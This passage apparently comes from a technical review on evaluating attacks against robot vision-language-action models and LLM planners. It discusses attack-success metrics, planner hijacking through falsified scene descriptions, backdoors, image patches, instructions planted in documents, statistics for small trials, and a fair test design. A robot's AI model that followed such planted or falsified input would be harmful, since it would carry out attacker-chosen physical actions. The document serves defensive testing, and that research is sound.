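An image attack counts as successful when the robot fails, and an instruction attack when the robot goes ahead with a command it should have refused. On one set of tasks, the image attack reduced OpenVLA's task success rate from 72.5 to 31.0 per cent, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 57 per cent. The instruction attack reduced it only to 55.0 per cent, which gives an ASR of 76 per cent, but would give 24 per cent under the image formula. Each formula suits the attack it was designed for, but comparing the two averages doesn't show which attack is more damaging.

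AttackVLA separately measured how often the task failed, how often the arm stayed still throughout, and how often it carried out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. On a real arm, a patch made the task fail 42.5 per cent of the time, and a backdoor attack produced the attacker's chosen movements 50 per cent of the time. These rates are close, but the backdoor had to meet a far stricter standard.

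### From a hijacked plan to a finished action

Success can also have two meanings within one experiment. In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish planning-level ASR, the share of trials in which the robot's plan serves the attacker's goal, from execution-level ASR, the share in which the surroundings end up as the attacker wanted. For $N$ trials with plans $p_i$, final states $x_i$ and the attacker's goal $G$,

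$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i \text{ serves } G], \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ satisfies } G].$$

Suppose an attacker hijacks the plan in 120 of 200 trials, and 54 of those trials end with the attacker's outcome. Then

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%, \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{54}{200} = 27\%, \qquad \frac{\text{E-ASR}}{\text{P-ASR}} = 0.45.$$

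The last figure is the transfer ratio. A second robot could have the same execution-level rate with only 60 hijacked plans if it carried out 54 of them. Its planner is hijacked less often, whereas the first robot is protected mainly by failing to execute hijacked plans, so giving the first robot a better gripper could make it more dangerous.

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the survey, measured both rates. The study falsified the written scene description that a planner receives and left the user's request unchanged. The table gives averages over three simulated environments.

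| Planning model | Plan hijacked | Attacker's outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna looks much safer than the other two models when judged by its plans, but the three differ by only two percentage points in what happened in the room.

A low execution rate doesn't prove that a safeguard worked, because the robot may also fail often at ordinary tasks. In one environment, the DeepSeek planner completed only 25.3 per cent of them. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing attack goals that were possible in the scene and counting only the samples in which the robot had succeeded without an attack. Testers could also openly ask the robot to produce the attacker's outcome. If it succeeds half the time, a transfer ratio of 0.45 means that hijacked plans succeed almost as often as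 plans made from open requests.

Planning-level success is harder to define when the attack creates a false observation. If a sticker makes the medicine box look like a spoiled carton, the plan to bin the carton matches the user's request. Testers therefore also need to record whether the robot described the scene correctly, if it produces a description. A VLA may not produce a readable plan at all, so the final state of the room is the only outcome testers can measure in the same way for every attack.

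### What ten trials can show

Runs on real robots are slow, so many experiments contain only ten trials per condition. If an attack never succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

A defence that stops all ten attacks in a demonstration could still let through almost one in three, because the upper limit of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 31 per cent. If it stops all of a hundred attacks, that limit falls to about 3.6 per cent.

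*CORE-RL* (2026) applies this exact method to learned controllers and explains that the interval contains the true rate at least as often as stated, however few trials there are. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), the Wilson interval, a common approximation, has an upper end of 28 per cent for no successes in ten trials. The choice of method affects the interval much less than the number of trials does.

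Success rates near 50 per cent are just as uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, gives them a margin of about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same number for real robots.

Comparing two attacks takes more trials than measuring one. A tester needs about 356 independent trials of each attack to tell a true success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one.

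All these calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one attack text, as in Dorzhiev's experiments, may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs ten different texts a hundred times each, and each text either always works or never does. If none works, the tester has a thousand failures but only ten independent results. The upper limit on the success rate for other texts of that kind is still 31 per cent, not the 0.4 per cent that a thousand independent trials would give. Testing a single patch repeatedly in one room has the same problem.

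### Different conditions for words and sensors

The table lists what tests of each channel need. A sign belongs in the right-hand column because of how it is delivered, but testers should also vary its wording, as they would for a document.

| | Digital text | Patches, signals and signs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions to vary | Wording and entry point: documents, memory, tool results, messages from other robots | Distance, angle, light and motion |
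| Attacker's effort | Many attempts, revised after each failure | Several separately made attacks, adjusted to the real sensor |
| Harmless comparison | Text of the same length and style | An ordinary object, note or lamp in the same place |
| Final test | The complete software, including retrieval and motor control | A real robot that keeps moving and sensing |
| Also measure | Clean task success, false stops, delay | Clean task success, false stops, delay |

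Testing with a fixed list of malicious texts measures resistance only to those texts. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a framework for software agents, instead uses an attacking model that observes the task as it runs and revises its approach after a failure. Each attempt starts in a fresh environment, so nothing left over from an earlier attempt can help. But the attacker gets at most two rounds, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve with the hundreds of tries allowed in Google DeepMind's tests.

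Where an attack enters the system matters as much as how many attempts the attacker gets. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes an attacker that refines its prompt over ten rounds, but every attack in the benchmark alters the user's own instruction. The results therefore can't show how well a guardrail would handle a planted document or a false memory.

Comparing an attack with harmless input can change how testers interpret the result. In the planner experiments by Liu and colleagues, the DeepSeek planner completed 45.3 per cent of ordinary tasks in one environment. When the researchers added harmless text that matched a standard prompt injection in length and style, the rate fell to 18.0 per cent. Extra text alone therefore caused most of the drop that a tester without this comparison might have blamed on malicious instructions. In the other two environments,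 harmless text did not reduce the rate. Patch tests need the same control, because an ordinary picture can also make a robot fail more often.

Testing every combination of physical conditions can take a long time. Four distances, three angles, three light levels and two speeds make 72 combinations, so testing a single attack would take 240 hours at 100 runs per combination and two minutes per run. A faster method is to draw the conditions for each run at random from a stated range. A hundred runs then give a usable average success rate for the whole range, though not for each distance. The range has to be realistic, because testers who keep a sign within a metre of the camera will get a much higher success rate than those who include distances of five metres.

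Testing shortcuts can remove the factors that make a physical attack difficult. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes tests of notices in a room, but the researchers inserted the words directly into the planner's list of observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera and text reader would make mistakes. Samarakoon and colleagues used a real camera in their printed-note experiment, but the arm never moved.

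### A defence can score perfectly and be useless

Li and colleagues tested a defence that added protective text to the user's instruction. It cut the success of their backdoor attack from an average of 75 per cent to zero. The defence would have ranked first on attack success rate alone, but it also cut the robot's success at its normal tasks to zero.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends publishing task performance together with attack results, along with the software versions, the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary under test. For robots, Liu and colleagues add false stops, delay, how often the defence intervenes, and how often the robot recovers afterwards. Testers should measure delay on the computer the robot will actually use, since a correct decision can arrive too late to prevent a collision.

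Measuring how often a defence stops a robot unnecessarily requires long tests without any attack. If a defence causes no false stops in 100 normal errands, the true rate could still be 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a household robot that ran 30 errands a day would stop for no reason about once a day, and its owner might well switch the defence off.

Testers should also try attacks that the defence wasn't trained on. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) tests a training method on disturbances that include both injected text and image noise, and keeps some kinds out of training. This shows whether the protection extends to unfamiliar disturbances, but an attacker who knows the defence is a harder test. If another model supervises the planner, Liu and colleagues also recommend in their survey that testers state whether the same false data or prompt could mislead both models.

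### From a simulator to a moving robot

The survey proposes three levels of testing. Level 1 uses standard simulators, where researchers can repeat thousands of runs and check the outcome exactly. Level 2 passes the disturbance through real sensors, for example by printing a patch and filming it with the robot's camera. Level 3 uses a real robot in a closed loop.

Simulators tend to idealise vision, movement, communication delays and safety stops. In *Phantom Menace*, for example, camera attacks did much more harm on the real arm than in simulation. Level 2 tests matter less for a planted document, because its text doesn't change with the light. Level 3 tests still matter, because a simulated arm may complete a movement that a real one can't, or fail at one that a real arm can complete.

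For dangerous tests at level 3, Liu and colleagues recommend a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions can affect the results. A slow arm gives a defence more time to react, so a delay that is harmless in the cage might matter at normal speed.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of real runs they need by combining them with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts the robot's real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one method of pairing real and simulated trials saved up to a quarter of the real trials when the two sets of results were closely correlated, and none when they were almost unrelated. Testers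 therefore need some paired runs to check the correlation before they can rely on the simulator.

### Has anyone tested both channels together?

The survey calls for a single suite of tasks that covers normal requests, malicious requests, planted instructions, disturbed sensors, false scene data, poisoned memory, altered commands and attacks that spread between robots. Testers would run every attack on tasks that the robot had completed without one, and the logs would cover the model, the plan, the action and the physical result.

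Using only tasks the robot has already completed doesn't remove all ordinary failures. If a robot completes each task 80 per cent of the time, it will fail about a fifth of the selected tasks on the next run even if nobody attacks it, so the suite would still need fresh runs without an attack.

No published benchmark appears to combine signals injected into sensors with instructions planted in documents. AttackVLA comes fairly close, because it applies image and text attacks to the same simulated tasks and includes tests on a real arm. Li and colleagues measured one text attack and one image attack by the share of trials in which the arm stayed still. The text attack froze OpenVLA in 79.1 per cent of trials, SpatialVLA in 6.9 per cent and π0-fast in none. The image attack, FreezeVLA, froze all three models more often, but this compares only one method from each channel, and the text attack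 changed the user's own instruction rather than planting one in a document.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, attacked OpenVLA with altered instructions, patches, image noise and combinations of text and image changes. Average failure rates ranged from 40 to 82 per cent for text, 48 to 85 per cent for noise and 96 to 100 per cent for the combinations. A patch on the robot's arm caused failure every time. The researchers ran only five trials per task and counted every failure as a success for the attack, even if the robot would have failed anyway. In other tests, OpenVLA failed nearly a quarter of these tasks without an attack, so the weakest text attack may have added less than 20 percentage points to the failure rate.

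*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest common test, but it doesn't include an attacker. It applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven VLAs on the same 40 simulated tasks and matched every disturbed run with a clean one, for a total of 93,800 runs. The table shows retention, the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal rate, averaged over the seven models.

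| Where the disturbance enters | Examples | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and position readings | Noise, missing data | 54.0% |
| Camera image | Blur, shadow, blocked view | 55.4% |
| User's instruction | Rewording, errors, a distracting instruction | 56.4% |
| Motor commands | Delay, lost commands | 60.8% |
| Surroundings | An extra object, changed motion | 73.8% |

On average, vision and language look about equally fragile, but individual models differ widely. A distracting instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with 0.4 per cent of its normal success, while five of the seven models kept more than 60 per cent at or near the mildest setting. The OpenVLA-OFT result agrees with the earlier finding that a spoofed voice command easily diverted the model. Strong motion blur left OpenVLA-OFT with 2.2 per cent of its normal success and TBD-VLA with about 68 per cent.

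The ranking of the channels by fragility also depends on which disturbances the researchers choose and how strong they make them. Guo and colleagues used a different set of 17 disturbances and found actions to be the most fragile part of a VLA, whereas Chen and colleagues found motor commands less fragile than vision or language. There is no natural way to decide how much blur equals one misleading sentence. A comparison of attacks can avoid that problem by giving every attacker the same goal and resources.

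### A fair comparison on one robot

Suppose a robot arm in a closed test cell has to put a dummy medicine box in a tray. A bin stands beside the tray, and the planner reads a page about storing medicine before each run. One team attacks with a patch, another with a printed note, and a third with text in the page. All three try to get the box into the bin. They have the same working hours and access to a copy of the system, and each team hands over ten separately made attacks before scoring begins.

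| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | Normal task success |
| The user openly asks for the box to go in the bin | How often the robot can reach the attacker's outcome |
| An ordinary picture where the patch would be | The effect of an unfamiliar object |
| A neutral note | The effect of extra writing in view |
| A harmless addition to the page | The effect of extra text |
| The patch, the hostile note and the hostile page, tested separately | The three attacks |

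The testers draw 100 combinations of starting position, light and viewing distance at random, then use the same 100 for all eight conditions in shuffled order. They record the robot's description of the scene, its plan, its commands, where the box ends up, and any stop or delay. The main result for each attack is how often the box lands in the bin, compared with the attack's harmless counterpart. The testers count other failures separately, because a patch may often make the arm miss without ever sending the box to the bin.

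The testers then add a defence, give the attackers the same number of hours to study it, and repeat all eight conditions. The two rounds take 1,600 runs, or about 53 hours at two minutes each. With ten attacks per channel, the results would describe those attacks fairly well but leave wide uncertainty about new ones.

If teams get equal hours, the one that writes text could try thousands of versions while another waits for a patch to print. Real attackers would have the same advantage, so a fair test should allow it. The testers could also publish the results after an equal number of attempts, to show how much of any difference comes from faster retries.
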